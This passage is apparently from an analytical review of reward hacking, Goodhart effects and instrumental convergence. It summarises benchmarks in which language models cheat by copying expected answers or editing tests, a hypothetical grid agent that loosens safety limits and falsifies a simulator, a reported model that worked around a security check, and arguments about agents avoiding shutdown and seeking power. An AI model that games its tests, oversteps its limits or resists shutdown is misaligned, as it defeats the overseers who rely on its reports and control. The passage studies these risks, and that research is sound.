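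Two of the five failures are also debatable. The larger COVID network imposed restrictions earlier and kept intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. It scored worse on the true reward because that reward included a political penalty that the proxy left out. The larger insulin network lowered the patient's medical risk but used more insulin at a higher total cost, which many doctors would call an improvement overall. The highway case is a clear failure but atypical, since it was the only one in which the proxy and true reward were negatively correlated. In most of the others, agents hacked a proxy that was positively correlated with the true reward.

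Pan and colleagues kept the objective fixed in the sense that each comparison used one unchanged proxy reward. But they trained every network separately, so they compared different agents and did not follow a single agent as it became more competent. Where the proxy reward rose with network size, we can reasonably conclude that the larger networks pursued much the same goal more effectively.

### A reward model pushed past its peak

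Gao and colleagues measured the decline in language models. Developers often train such models by asking people which of two replies they prefer and fitting a *reward model* that predicts their answers. They then train the language model to write replies that the reward model scores highly. Because human judgments are expensive, Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences, and then optimized language models to score highly on those proxies.

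They did this in two ways. In *best-of-n* sampling, the language model writes *n* replies and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's scores change the language model itself. To measure how far optimization had moved the model from its starting point, they used *d*, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The gold score *R*, starting from zero, closely followed

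*R* = *d*(α − β*d*) for best-of-*n*

*R* = *d*(α − β log *d*) for reinforcement learning

with different values of α and β for each method and reward model. Here α describes the initial gain and β the rate at which it turns into a loss. The best-of-*n* curve has the same shape as the worth of a long reply. It peaks at *d* = α/2β and is back at zero at *d* = α/β. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1), about 37% of the distance at which the whole gain is gone.

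For best-of-*n*, the KL divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so each distance corresponds to a number of replies. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score would peak at about 150 replies, and the gain would vanish at about 24 million. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data on up to 1,000 replies, then found that it still held for up to 60,000.

Regressional noise can't explain these curves, because the gold score would have kept rising if the errors were normally distributed. Gao and colleagues mainly blame extremal Goodhart, in which optimization produces replies unlike any in the proxy's training data. Kwa and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion. They examined the scores of two publicly available reward models and found them consistent with light tails, though one test was ambiguous. If independent, light-tailed error can't produce a decline,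 then the most likely explanation of Gao's results is that the error depends on the true value. Kwa and colleagues admit that a more powerful search might still find heavy tails.

Both the proxy and the gold model stayed fixed while the amount of optimization grew, so this is good evidence that optimizing an unchanged measure harder can reduce what the measure is meant to track. The gold model is only an imitation of human judgment, and the experiment misses any errors that people and the gold model share. Later papers still accept the finding, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats this study as the closest empirical precedent for its own.

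Gao and colleagues' results on language model size fit poorly with the simple claim that more capable agents over-optimize more. They optimized two models, with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, against the same proxy. The larger model performed better overall and gained less from optimization. Its gold score peaked at almost the same distance as the smaller model's, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same.

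Gao and colleagues infer that the larger model did not apply more optimization pressure to the proxy reward model. Its size seems to have improved the replies it started with instead. So an agent will overshoot if greater competence means searching a faulty proxy harder, but not necessarily if it means knowing more and writing better. The comparison covers only two sizes, and Gao and colleagues caution that their curves may not hold for systems that can deliberately manipulate the proxy, which the models they tested could not do.

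*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. The same reinforcement learning curve also fitted these methods well, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. But the smaller models relied more heavily on simple features such as reply length, so in this respect the weaker agents used the faulty signal more crudely.

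Competence can also improve the measure. In Gao's experiments, β fell smoothly as the proxy reward model grew, so larger proxies withstood more optimization. That trend may not hold across models from different developers. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight public reward models on pairs of replies, one good and one written to exploit the scoring. The models scored the good reply higher in 68% to 84% of pairs on average, and a model with 20 billion parameters did worse in most categories than models with 3 and 8 billion.

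### Hacking rates in successive language models

In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) assume that reward hacking gets worse as models get smarter, and they propose an explanation. Designers compress many human concerns into a single score, strong optimization exploits whatever the score leaves out, and models and their evaluators adapt to each other without removing the blind spots. This would plausibly explain such a trend, but measurements across recent models show a much less consistent pattern.

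Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, gave ten language models the same 154 hard programming problems and the same tools. A 2026 version extends the results to models as recent as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model had access to the file with the test cases, so it could cheat by copying the expected answers into its program or by editing the tests so that any program passed. Gabor and colleagues found no significant overall trend in cheating over time. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, those that solved more problems cheated less. Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated unusually often on ordinary problems.

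*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) provides similar evidence from tasks that involve using tools. Exploit rates ranged from 0% for two Claude models to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The table shows five of the tested models.

| Model | Tasks solved | Exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 82.0% | 0.6% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% |
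| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | 76.1% | 0.8% |

Both studies assigned every model the same task, but there is no reason to think the models had the same final goal. Developers trained them on different data with different rewards, and some may have trained theirs specifically not to cheat. A falling rate might therefore reflect a better goal rather than greater skill at pursuing the same one. Likewise, a rising rate would not have shown that competence alone was the cause.

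Skill could also lower the rate of cheating directly, because a model that can solve a problem honestly has less need to cheat. EvilGenie contains a rough test of this. In nine of its problems, the tests reject some valid answers, so an honest solution may fail. OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5, copied in expected answers on four of those nine but on only one of the 145 ordinary problems. The model was the same in both cases, and presumably so was its goal. Nine problems is a very small sample, but the difference is large.

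If that is the explanation, a fixed set of problems will make each new generation of models look more honest than it is. Gabor and colleagues raise the possibility that hacking has moved to harder tasks, where the newer models still struggle. But *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that models hacked less often on a harder set of programming problems than on an easier one, apparently because the cheating itself was harder to carry out. Harder tasks give a model more reason to cheat but less chance of cheating successfully, so the hacking rate could rise or fall as skill improves.

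The same paper also tracks individual models as they train on a fixed reward. In two of the models that learned to hack, cheating began as their true reward levelled off, and in two others it began as their true reward dropped. This resembles the turn in Gao's curves. Other models trained on the same reward did not learn to hack. Although the proxy stayed constant, reinforcement learning changes inclinations as well as skills, so training may have made the score itself a model's goal.

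*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) avoids that problem because it does no training between measurements. Models played ten games in a row of Wordle, a word-guessing game. They had a memory of earlier games and a hidden way to obtain the solution. They often needed several games to discover the hack, and used it far more often after the first time. In the terms used for boundaries, experience raised *f*, the chance of finding a way. Some of the later increase may be an artifact, since runs that contain a first hack come disproportionately from models inclined to hack. A first hack may also make a second seem acceptable. Neither point explains the delay before the first hack. The models had the same weights and task in the first game as in later ones, and apparently just hadn't found the hack yet.

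## Proofs that a fixed objective can turn harmful, and what they assume

Experiments show that optimizing an unchanged proxy harder sometimes does harm, but they can't show whether that harm is unavoidable. Two papers address this question with proofs. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study a proxy that leaves out something the user cares about. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study how much a designer would have to specify about an objective before a very capable agent could optimize it safely.

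### A proxy that leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe the world as a list of attributes, and the user's utility rises with each. The attributes draw on shared resources, so past some point the agent can raise one only by lowering another. The designer gives the agent a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes. The agent then changes the world step by step until the proxy score is as high as possible.

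Their example is a content feed with four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity, and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. Suppose, with invented starting values, that revenue and engagement quality begin at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, totaling 16. As the agent shifts resources toward the proxy, the total first rises to 20, when all four attributes equal 5, then falls to about 14.1, when diversity and well-being reach zero.

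If the agent settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits will be at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the agent could lower one further and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes. This outcome need not be disastrous. In the feed example, the lowest value is zero, and the user ends up only slightly worse off than at the start.

### A case with two attributes

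A simpler feed shows when the loss becomes serious. Let revenue *x* start at 0 and well-being *y* start at 10. The first ads reduce well-being only a little and later ones reduce it more, so that *y* = 10 − *x*²/10. The user values both equally, so the total value is 10 + *x* − *x*²/10, but the proxy includes only revenue.

| Revenue (the proxy) | Well-being | Total worth to the user |
|---|---|---|
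| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 20 | −30 | −10 |
| 30 | −80 | −50 |

A more competent agent with the same goal reaches rows further down this table. The user ends up better off than at the start if the agent can't raise revenue above 5, but worse off if it raises revenue above 10.

How far the total can fall depends on how low well-being can go. If well-being can't drop below zero, revenue stops at 10 and the user is back where he began. If it can drop to −80, the total ends at −50. The main theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell generalizes this. For any level of utility, however low, full optimization of the proxy will leave the user at or below that level if an omitted attribute can fall far enough and a condition explained below is met. This holds for any starting state, any optimization method and any choice of attributes for the proxy, as long as the proxy omits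 at least one.

Among the possible states that leave the user at or above the chosen level, one has the highest proxy score. From that state, the agent can lower an omitted attribute and use the freed resources to increase a counted one, which raises the score. The new state scores higher than every state at or above the level, so it must leave the user below the level. An agent that maximizes the score will therefore also leave the user below it.

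This argument works only if a highest-scoring state exists, which the theorem's condition guarantees. The condition is that the set of states that are both possible and good enough is *compact*, which here means roughly that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns tend to make the set compact. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the utility gained per unit of shared resource that the agent puts into that attribute. In the two-attribute feed, the sensitivity is 5/*x* for revenue and 1 for well-being, so shifting resources to revenue raises utility until *x* reaches 5.

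The condition fails when the rate of exchange is constant. If each added point of revenue always reduced well-being by half a point, the user would gain half a point overall, and an agent that maximized revenue forever would do no harm. An agent that maximized only well-being would still do harm, because each point it added would reduce revenue by two points. So when the condition fails, at least one incomplete proxy is not guaranteed to cause a loss, but others may still be.

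A proxy that includes the missing attribute can still lead to harm if it gives that attribute the wrong weight. If the proxy for the two-attribute feed gives well-being a weight *w*, the agent stops at a revenue of 5/*w*. A weight of 1 gives the user the best total, 12.5. At a weight of 0.5 the total is back to 10, and at 0.1 revenue rises to 50 and the total falls to −190.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that a small misplaced reward can also do great damage. In its main example, reaching the final goal brings a large reward *M* but then keeps the agent in an ordinary state for a very long time. If the proxy also rewards an instrumental goal, the agent can average *M*/20 by staying at that goal. This is more than it would average by going for the final goal, so it never does.

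Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the problem disappears if the agent holds every omitted attribute fixed, since any gain in the proxy is then a gain for the user. Suppose the two-attribute feed starts with some resources unused, at a revenue of 0 and a well-being of 6. The agent could raise revenue to about 6.3 without changing well-being, which would raise the total from 6 to 12.3. But the agent would have to avoid changing many things that nobody has listed. In the same model, a user who keeps revising the proxy can also keep gaining if the agent wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough.

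### Random behavior as the harmless baseline

Marklund and colleagues use a model without the attributes and the shared resources. The designer's *true reward* gives each outcome a value between −1 and 1. The agent receives a proxy reward instead, learns exactly how its environment works, and follows the policy (its overall plan of action) with the highest expected proxy reward. Both rewards are *consequentialist*, meaning they depend only on outcomes, not on the actions that led to them.

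Their baseline is an *uninformed policy*, one that reflects no knowledge of the environment or of what the designer wants. For example, a humanoid robot that runs on an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but nearly harmless, because causing serious damage takes skill. The paper calls the best average reward an uninformed policy can earn the *contemporary value*, since it represents how things are before anyone has deployed an AI.

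If the robot understood the world perfectly and were told to maximize an *uninformed reward*, such as the output of an untrained network that scores camera images, it would rearrange the world to produce whatever images the network scores highly. The result might look nothing like the world people live in. The *primordial value* is the best average that this kind of optimization can achieve. Marklund and colleagues have in mind cases where the primordial value is near zero and the contemporary value is well above it.

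They define catastrophe as an average true reward below a safety threshold. The threshold can be anywhere from half a standard deviation of the reward above the primordial value up to the contemporary value. This definition is broader than the word suggests, because with the threshold at the top of that range, an agent that did slightly worse on average than the fallen robot would count as catastrophic.

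The paper's practical example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. If it acts at random, it will rarely get a change accepted. A very capable agent, told to reduce outages and pass periodic simulation tests, notices that most outages are protective shutdowns triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. It loosens the limits and alters the simulator so that its code still passes. This reduces the number of outages but increases the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

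### How much a safe proxy has to convey

Theorem 1 of Marklund and colleagues gives a lower bound on the information that a proxy must carry about the true reward if full optimization is to stay above the threshold. The designer writes the proxy without knowing which outcomes the agent will be able to bring about, so specifying one good outcome is not enough, because it may be impossible. The proxy also needs fallbacks, and the total information required is roughly the number of fallbacks times the information for each.

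An outcome's *attainability* is the chance that a fully informed agent could bring it about if it tried, averaged over all the environments the designer considers possible. Suppose every outcome has an attainability of one in a thousand, and one outcome in a hundred is good. The outcomes are dealt at random into 1,000 piles, and only the outcomes in one pile are attainable. The designer doesn't know which pile that is, but the agent does, and it takes the outcome with the highest proxy score in that pile.

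The agent will get a good outcome half the time only if the top-scoring outcome is good in about half of the piles. With a random proxy, it would be good in 1% of them. Raising that share to 50% takes at least 2.3 bits of information per pile. Nothing the designer conveys about one pile helps with another, so the total is at least 2,300 bits.

In symbols, the bound is

*I* ≥ (1/*a*) × *D*(*v* ‖ *q*)

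where *I* is the information the proxy carries about the true reward, *a* is the attainability of the most attainable outcome, and *v* is the safety threshold. The baseline term *q* is the share of good outcomes in the example with piles. In the general theorem it is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the reward. The divergence *D* measures how hard it is to get from *q* to *v*:

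*D*(*v* ‖ *q*) = *v* log₂(*v*/*q*) + (1 − *v*) log₂((1 − *v*)/(1 − *q*))

With *v* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.01, this comes to 2.82 − 0.49, or about 2.3 bits. With a lower threshold, "catastrophe" means a worse outcome, but one that is easier to avoid. At *v* = 0.1, the divergence is only about 0.2 bits.

The table keeps the threshold at 0.5 and varies the other two inputs.

| Baseline term | Attainability | Minimum information | As a file |
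|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | One in a million | 2.3 million bits | 290 kilobytes |
| 0.01 | One in a trillion | 2.3 trillion bits | 290 gigabytes |
| One in a million | One in a million | 9 million bits | 1.1 megabytes |
| One in a million | One in a trillion | 9 trillion bits | 1.1 terabytes |

The baseline term has little effect because it enters through a logarithm, while the whole result is divided by the attainability. If the attainability is one in a million, the designer must convey at least about as much data as the text of a short novel. Judging which of two replies is better conveys no more than one bit per judgment, so 2.3 million judgments might be enough, and a company could pay for that many. If the attainability is one in a trillion, the designer would need nearly 300 judgments from every person on Earth.

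The figures are minimums, so a proxy that meets them may still be unsafe. When a figure is low, this theorem doesn't rule out a safe proxy, but we still may not know how to write one.

Marklund and colleagues estimate that far more information is needed. For the coding agent, an outcome is the whole stream of future prompts, data and logs, and they suggest that specifying one might take terabytes. A sufficient list of fallbacks might contain millions or billions of outcomes, and specifying them all would take a prohibitive amount of information.

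That reading also assumes that good outcomes are extremely rare. Picking out a good outcome can take far less information than describing it in full. If one outcome in a hundred is good, pointing to a good one takes fewer than seven bits on average, however long its full description is. For the divergence to reach even one terabyte, only about one outcome in 2 to the power of 16 trillion could be good.

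Good outcomes could be that rare, because nearly all possible streams of data are noise. But Theorem 1 also assumes that whether an outcome is attainable is independent of whether it is good. Under that assumption, if nearly all streams were worthless, nearly all the streams an agent could bring about would be worthless too. In reality, the streams an agent can bring about and the streams people want are both far more orderly than random data, so they overlap much more than they would if they were independent.

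People have also spent centuries arranging the world to suit themselves, so its current state is evidence of what they want. Marklund and colleagues mention learning from the environment as a way to reduce the designer's burden, but they exclude it from their theorems.

### When good outcomes resemble each other

Theorem 1 assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that knew a blackout on Monday was bad would have learned nothing about a blackout on Tuesday. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and relax the assumption in Theorem 2. They sort the outcomes into *cells*, where outcomes in the same cell have the same reward and the rewards of different cells are independent. The bound keeps its form, except that *a* is now the attainability of the most attainable cell, meaning the chance that the agent can bring about some outcome in it.

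They argue that this may not help. If the environment is deterministic and the outcomes in a cell are either all attainable or all unattainable, a cell is no easier to reach than a single outcome, and the bound stays as large as before.

Suppose instead that a cell contains a trillion versions of "the grid runs normally all year", each with an independent one-in-a-trillion chance of being attainable. There is then about a 63% chance that the agent can bring about at least one of them. With the baseline term still at 0.01, the minimum falls from 2.3 trillion bits to 3.7 bits.

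Real cells probably lie between these extremes. When a downed power line rules out one version of a normal year, it also rules out many similar versions, but not all of them. This correlation largely determines whether a safe proxy needs a trivial or a prohibitive amount of information, and nobody has measured it.

The bound also depends only on the most attainable cell. If, in 90% of environments, a capable agent could keep the grid running as it did last year, the minimum would be 2.6 bits. A proxy that rewarded only this outcome would waste most of the agent's ability, but Theorem 2 gives no reason to think it unsafe. The designer would still have to define "as it did last year" so that the agent couldn't satisfy the definition with falsified sensor readings.

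### The same proxy under limited optimization

Theorem 3, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law, is about an agent that optimizes less. The agent starts with an even mixture of the best uninformed policies and shifts toward those with higher proxy scores. It multiplies each policy's weight by *e*^(λ × expected proxy score), where λ sets the strength of the shift. Under the theorem, for any limit on information, however small, there is a proxy within that limit and a value of λ at which the agent beats the contemporary value on average.

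The proof constructs such a proxy by adding random noise to a small fraction of the true reward. When λ is small, the agent's average gain is proportional to that fraction and to how much the starting policies differ in true value. The proof requires only that they sometimes differ, since otherwise the agent would have nothing to choose between.

A hypothetical case shows how the same proxy can help and then harm. Of a million policies, half are worth 0.6 to the designer and score 1 on the proxy. All but one of the rest are worth 0.4 and score 0. The last policy exploits a loophole, so it scores 3 but is worth −1. Nobody can tell the policies apart in advance, so the baseline is a random choice, which is worth about 0.5 on average.

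| Optimization pressure (λ) | Chance of using the loophole | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.001% | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.08% | 0.59 |
| 5 | 4% | 0.53 |
| 10 | 99.9% | −1.00 |

More optimization improves the outcome from λ = 0 to λ = 3, so someone extending the trend would expect λ = 10 to be better still.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* gives a geometric reason why optimization tends to help at first. If policies are points in space, each reward has a direction in which it rises fastest. When the proxy's direction is less than 90 degrees from the true reward's, a step in the proxy's direction raises both, as long as the agent has room to move freely. Once the agent reaches the boundary of the possible policies, it has to turn and move along that boundary, where the proxy can rise while the true reward falls. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) similarly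 argues that developers of general-purpose AI can contain the risk from a flawed objective by limiting optimization.

Theorem 3 shows that a suitable proxy and λ exist, but it doesn't help a designer find them, and the gain may be tiny. The theorem's agent also never uses a policy outside its starting mixture, however large λ becomes. Raising λ therefore leads to full optimization only if the mixture contains every policy, as it does when the designer has no reason to expect any one policy to do better than another.

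Marklund and colleagues see two common training practices as versions of this limit: penalizing a language model for moving too far from its original behavior, and stopping training early. Both limit what the agent learns about its environment, and therefore the good it can do.

### Where harm begins, and for which systems

None of these theorems gives the level of competence at which harm begins. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe where optimization ends up if it continues indefinitely, and Theorems 1 and 2 of Marklund and colleagues apply to an agent that knows its environment exactly and always finds the best policy. In the two-attribute feed, the user fell below the starting point once revenue passed 10, but only because of the made-up loss of *x*²/10. With a loss of *x*²/100, the user would have stayed ahead until revenue reached 100. The same theorem covers both feeds, and it would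 hold even if no real agent ever reached the point of harm.

The guarantees also don't hold if someone changes the proxy while the agent is at work. Marklund and colleagues note that designers can't list every loophole beforehand but can usually patch one once they have identified it. Patching works as long as people notice each failure and can recover from it, and they may not be able to recover from a blackout across a whole grid.

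The theorems of Marklund and colleagues also assume that the objective scores only outcomes. They don't cover objectives that Marklund and colleagues call *deontological*, such as forbidding the coding agent to loosen a safety limit, whatever the result, or training it to imitate what human engineers do. Such objectives require the designer to know which actions are acceptable, whereas an outcome-based objective can reward a cure for cancer without anyone knowing how to find one. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because an outcome-based reward can penalize a log entry showing that the agent loosened a limit, though a capable agent might then falsify the log.

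Marklund and colleagues claim in their abstract that their results apply to any objective produced by modern industrial AI development. This claim about objectives doesn't carry over directly to trained systems. Developers often stop training early and deploy a model whose parameters no longer change, and Marklund and colleagues concede in their conclusion that such a model is not explicitly optimizing a consequentialist objective when people use it. It may still behave as if it were, and the researchers leave open the conditions under which it would be safe. The paper dates from March 2026 and appears to have drawn no published reply so far.

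## Harmful means to a harmless end

Suppose an agent's final goal is to keep an archive of weather records complete. A complete archive harms nobody, but the goal gives the agent reasons to stay switched on so it can keep adding records, to get more storage for them, and to gain access to many computers in case one fails. It could do harm in pursuing any of these, for example by blocking an operator who tries to turn it off or by taking over computers that a hospital needs.

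Stephen Omohundro, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will*, argue that much the same is true of most final goals. Their claim, known as *instrumental convergence*, is that some instrumental goals make success more likely for many different final goals and in many different situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, lists the instrumental goals usually proposed, including survival, resources, information and open options, and treats most of them as forms of power.

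This argument applies even if the agent has no will to live and wants nothing in the human sense. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, explains it with Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity, that certain conditions have to hold if a thing is to serve a given end. For example, the agent has to be running to archive records.

### What competence adds

A weak archive agent also stops archiving when someone switches it off, but it may not realize this could happen, and it may not know how to prevent it. A more competent agent can recognize that staying on would help it archive, and can act to prevent the shutdown.

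Competence also affects whether such a means is worth the time it takes. Suppose the agent archives one batch of records a day, but could stop for some days to get a second computer that would double its rate. If getting the computer takes 10 days and the agent has *T* days in all, it will archive 2(*T* − 10) batches with the second computer and *T* without it, so it gains only if *T* is more than 20. A more skilled agent that needs just two days to get the computer gains if it has more than four days in all. So if both have a week, the slower agent will ignore the second computer and the faster one will get it, although they have the same goal.

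This gives the agent a reason to get a computer, but not to steal one in particular. If it can buy one cheaply, the purchase harms nobody. The agent does harm when a harmful method is the easiest or the only one, and its goal gives too little weight to the damage.

### Counting the goals that favor staying on

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a version of this argument that applies to reinforcement learning. In a simple example, an agent can either go left and shut down for good, or go right, stay on and settle in any one of three other end states. It maximizes its average reward over an unlimited time, so only the end state matters.

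Suppose nobody knows the agent's goal, and we draw the reward for each of the four end states independently from the same continuous distribution. Each state, including shutdown, is then equally likely to have the highest reward. The best state is on the right branch with probability 3/4 only because that branch contains three of the four states.

The argument does not need random draws. The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. The 4 goes to shutdown in 6 of them and to an end state on the right in 18. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that if the larger branch contains a copy of the smaller one, then for any starting rewards, at least as many rearrangements favor the larger branch as the smaller.

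"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" concludes that agents maximizing average reward tend to avoid shutdown, because shutdown usually leads to a single state with no way out. In Pac-Man, a player caught by a ghost ends in one "game over" state, while a living player can still reach thousands of others. Most reward functions therefore favor staying alive, including ones unrelated to the game's score.

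Turner and colleagues define the *power* of a position as how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over possible goals. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a position that leads to one end state has a power of 1/2, and one that offers a choice of three has a power of 3/4. Power in this sense need not threaten anyone. For example, an agent moving through a room tends to avoid breaking a vase, because breaking it would reduce the agent's options.

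The three-in-four figure is a share of goals. It doesn't measure the effect of competence, because the theorems are about optimal policies, which means agents that already choose perfectly. Suppose instead that an agent takes the branch its goal favors with probability *k*, and otherwise picks a branch at random, so that a higher *k* means greater competence. Averaged over goals, its chance of staying on is 0.5 + 0.25*k*, which rises from a half to three quarters as *k* goes from 0 to 1. For a particular agent, the effect depends on its goal. The same increase in *k* raises the chance to 1 if the goal ranks shutdown below one of the other states, and lowers it to 0 if the goal ranks shutdown highest. The three-in-four figure doesn't show which kind of goal a particular agent has.

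Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal in complex settings and that real agents rarely see everything relevant, but they expect their main conclusions to apply in these cases too. They also conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They write that they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers anyone else.

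### Dreamland and the trouble with counting

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that the count depends on how the world is divided into states. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with *Dreamland*, a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most draws favor entering it. In the small case, replacing shutdown with 12 sheep-counting states would cut the share of draws that favor the right branch from 3 in 4 to 3 in 15.

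Thorstad thinks the argument has a problem either way. If agents really would prefer Dreamland, designers can remove the danger by building one. It is more plausible that a sophisticated agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much alike. In that case, we can predict little about what it will do from the number of states, and that number no longer shows that it will avoid shutdown.

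He also objects to reasoning from rearranged goals. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Someone could imagine swapping the values he places on those outcomes, or list many other crimes he might commit against her, but this doesn't make him likely to commit one. Training doesn't assign rewards to outcomes at random either. Turner and colleagues partly concede this, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward.

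This is a good reason not to read "three in four" as the probability that a real system will resist being shut down. It is less reassuring when we know the agent's goal. We can tell, without counting rearrangements, that the archive agent adds no records while it is off.

### Comparing positions by what they allow

Tarsney avoids counting states by asking what results an agent can bring about from each position, where a "result" is a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes. Suppose position X allows every result that position Y does, and some others. Tarsney proves that an agent with a randomly generated goal is then more likely to choose X. If X extends the range of results in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it. Survival roughly meets the first condition, because a surviving agent could do nothing and get the same result as if someone had destroyed it.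 Free information meets it too, at least in its weaker form, because an agent can always ignore what it learns.

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, is skeptical of arguments of this kind. In a passage quoted by Tarsney, he points out that if "power" means being able to pursue one's ends without cost, then power is useful by definition, which is uninteresting. Tarsney replies that his own results also have implications for costs. If X extends Y in every direction, any agent that cares about outcomes at all will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach X.

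Real choices rarely offer such a clean comparison, since most open some options and close others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. In his proof, an agent facing ten possible outcomes chooses between two abilities. It can rule out one outcome and leave the other nine equally likely, or raise the chance of one outcome to 1/4 and leave the other nine at 1/12 each. The table shows how much each ability is worth to two agents that value every outcome at 0 or 1.

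| | Ruling out one outcome | Favoring one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that likes nine of the ten outcomes | 1 | 0.92 |
| Agent that likes only one outcome | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The agent that is easy to please wants protection against the one bad outcome, while the one that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one good outcome. No ranking of the two abilities by power would predict both choices.

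Tarsney makes an exception for near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most agents would find this attractive unless their prospects were already very good or seeking it had very serious downsides. Instrumental convergence is therefore more useful for predicting the behavior of agents competent enough to have a real chance of gaining such power. It is much less useful when there are many strong rivals and even the most powerful agent has no realistic chance of controlling everything.

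Gallow's results are mixed. He finds that rationality biases even an agent with randomly selected desires toward choices that leave less to chance and toward keeping its present desires. According to Thorstad, Gallow also finds some bias toward keeping options open, but argues that disempowering people might close options by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with.

### From wanting some power to taking all of it

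An agent may not pursue power even if power would help it, and an agent that pursues some power may stop far short of disempowering humanity. Thorstad argues that the case for catastrophe needs the claim that agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity, while its defenders mostly support the weaker claims that power would help agents or that agents would seek some of it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about nation-states. A state may seek power without wanting to obliterate its competitors, because it gives at least some weight to the welfare of people abroad.

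Both examples depend on how large that weight is. A small weight was enough to rule out plan B because its advantage was slight. Near-absolute power could offer an agent an enormous advantage, so a modest concern for others might stop it from committing small thefts but not from attempting a takeover. Similarly, a person who would not rob a bank for money might consider it if the vault held a cure for his child.

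Thorstad expects capable systems to have more than a modest concern for human values, because language models understand those values well. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is some evidence that a badly worded instruction need not become a single-minded goal. But this was a conversation, and the model had no task that refusing would have hindered. OpenAI's long-running model knowingly worked around a security check while it was trying to finish a task, so understanding a limit did not ensure that the model obeyed it.

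### How far ahead the agent looks

Rohin Shah, who leads work on AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, is one of Turner's co-authors, but he does not expect catastrophic power-seeking by default. Speaking for himself, he told 80,000 Hours that developers will run reinforcement learning over tasks that last "a week or a month at most". If such training goes wrong, he predicts a system that grabs whatever reward it can within that time, because taking over the world would be useful only for a much longer-range goal. He accepts that a model trained on short tasks might behave deceptively on long ones too, so he considers the danger plausible enough to work on.

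The example of the second computer partly supports him. An agent that looks only a week ahead has no reason to make an investment that takes 10 days, but it does once it can make that investment in two. The same short horizon therefore rules out fewer detours as agents get faster. A week would still be very little time to take over the world, so greater speed first affects smaller seizures of access or computing power.

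Shah also says that well-aligned models will pursue convergent instrumental goals, because most of these are a good idea whatever the final goal is. A helpful assistant, for example, makes backups and asks for the access it needs. Gathering resources is therefore not enough to show that an agent has a bad final goal or uses harmful means.

### One model at sixteen stages of training

In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson tested whether reinforcement learning makes a language model give more answers that favor such means. They used OLMo-3-7B-Think, whose developers have released *checkpoints*, copies of the model saved at successive stages of training. The developers trained the model first on example answers, then on preferences between answers, and finally by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such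 as mathematics and code.

Alparslan and colleagues gave 16 checkpoints the same 76 written scenarios from the InstrumentalEval benchmark. In one, the model manages a three-person project. A team member falls ill on the first day, and the model has to report to a boss who may replace it if he thinks the project will fail. GPT-4o then judged whether each answer showed behavior such as deception, shutdown evasion or self-replication. The table shows five of the checkpoints.

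| Checkpoint | Instrumental answers out of 76 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
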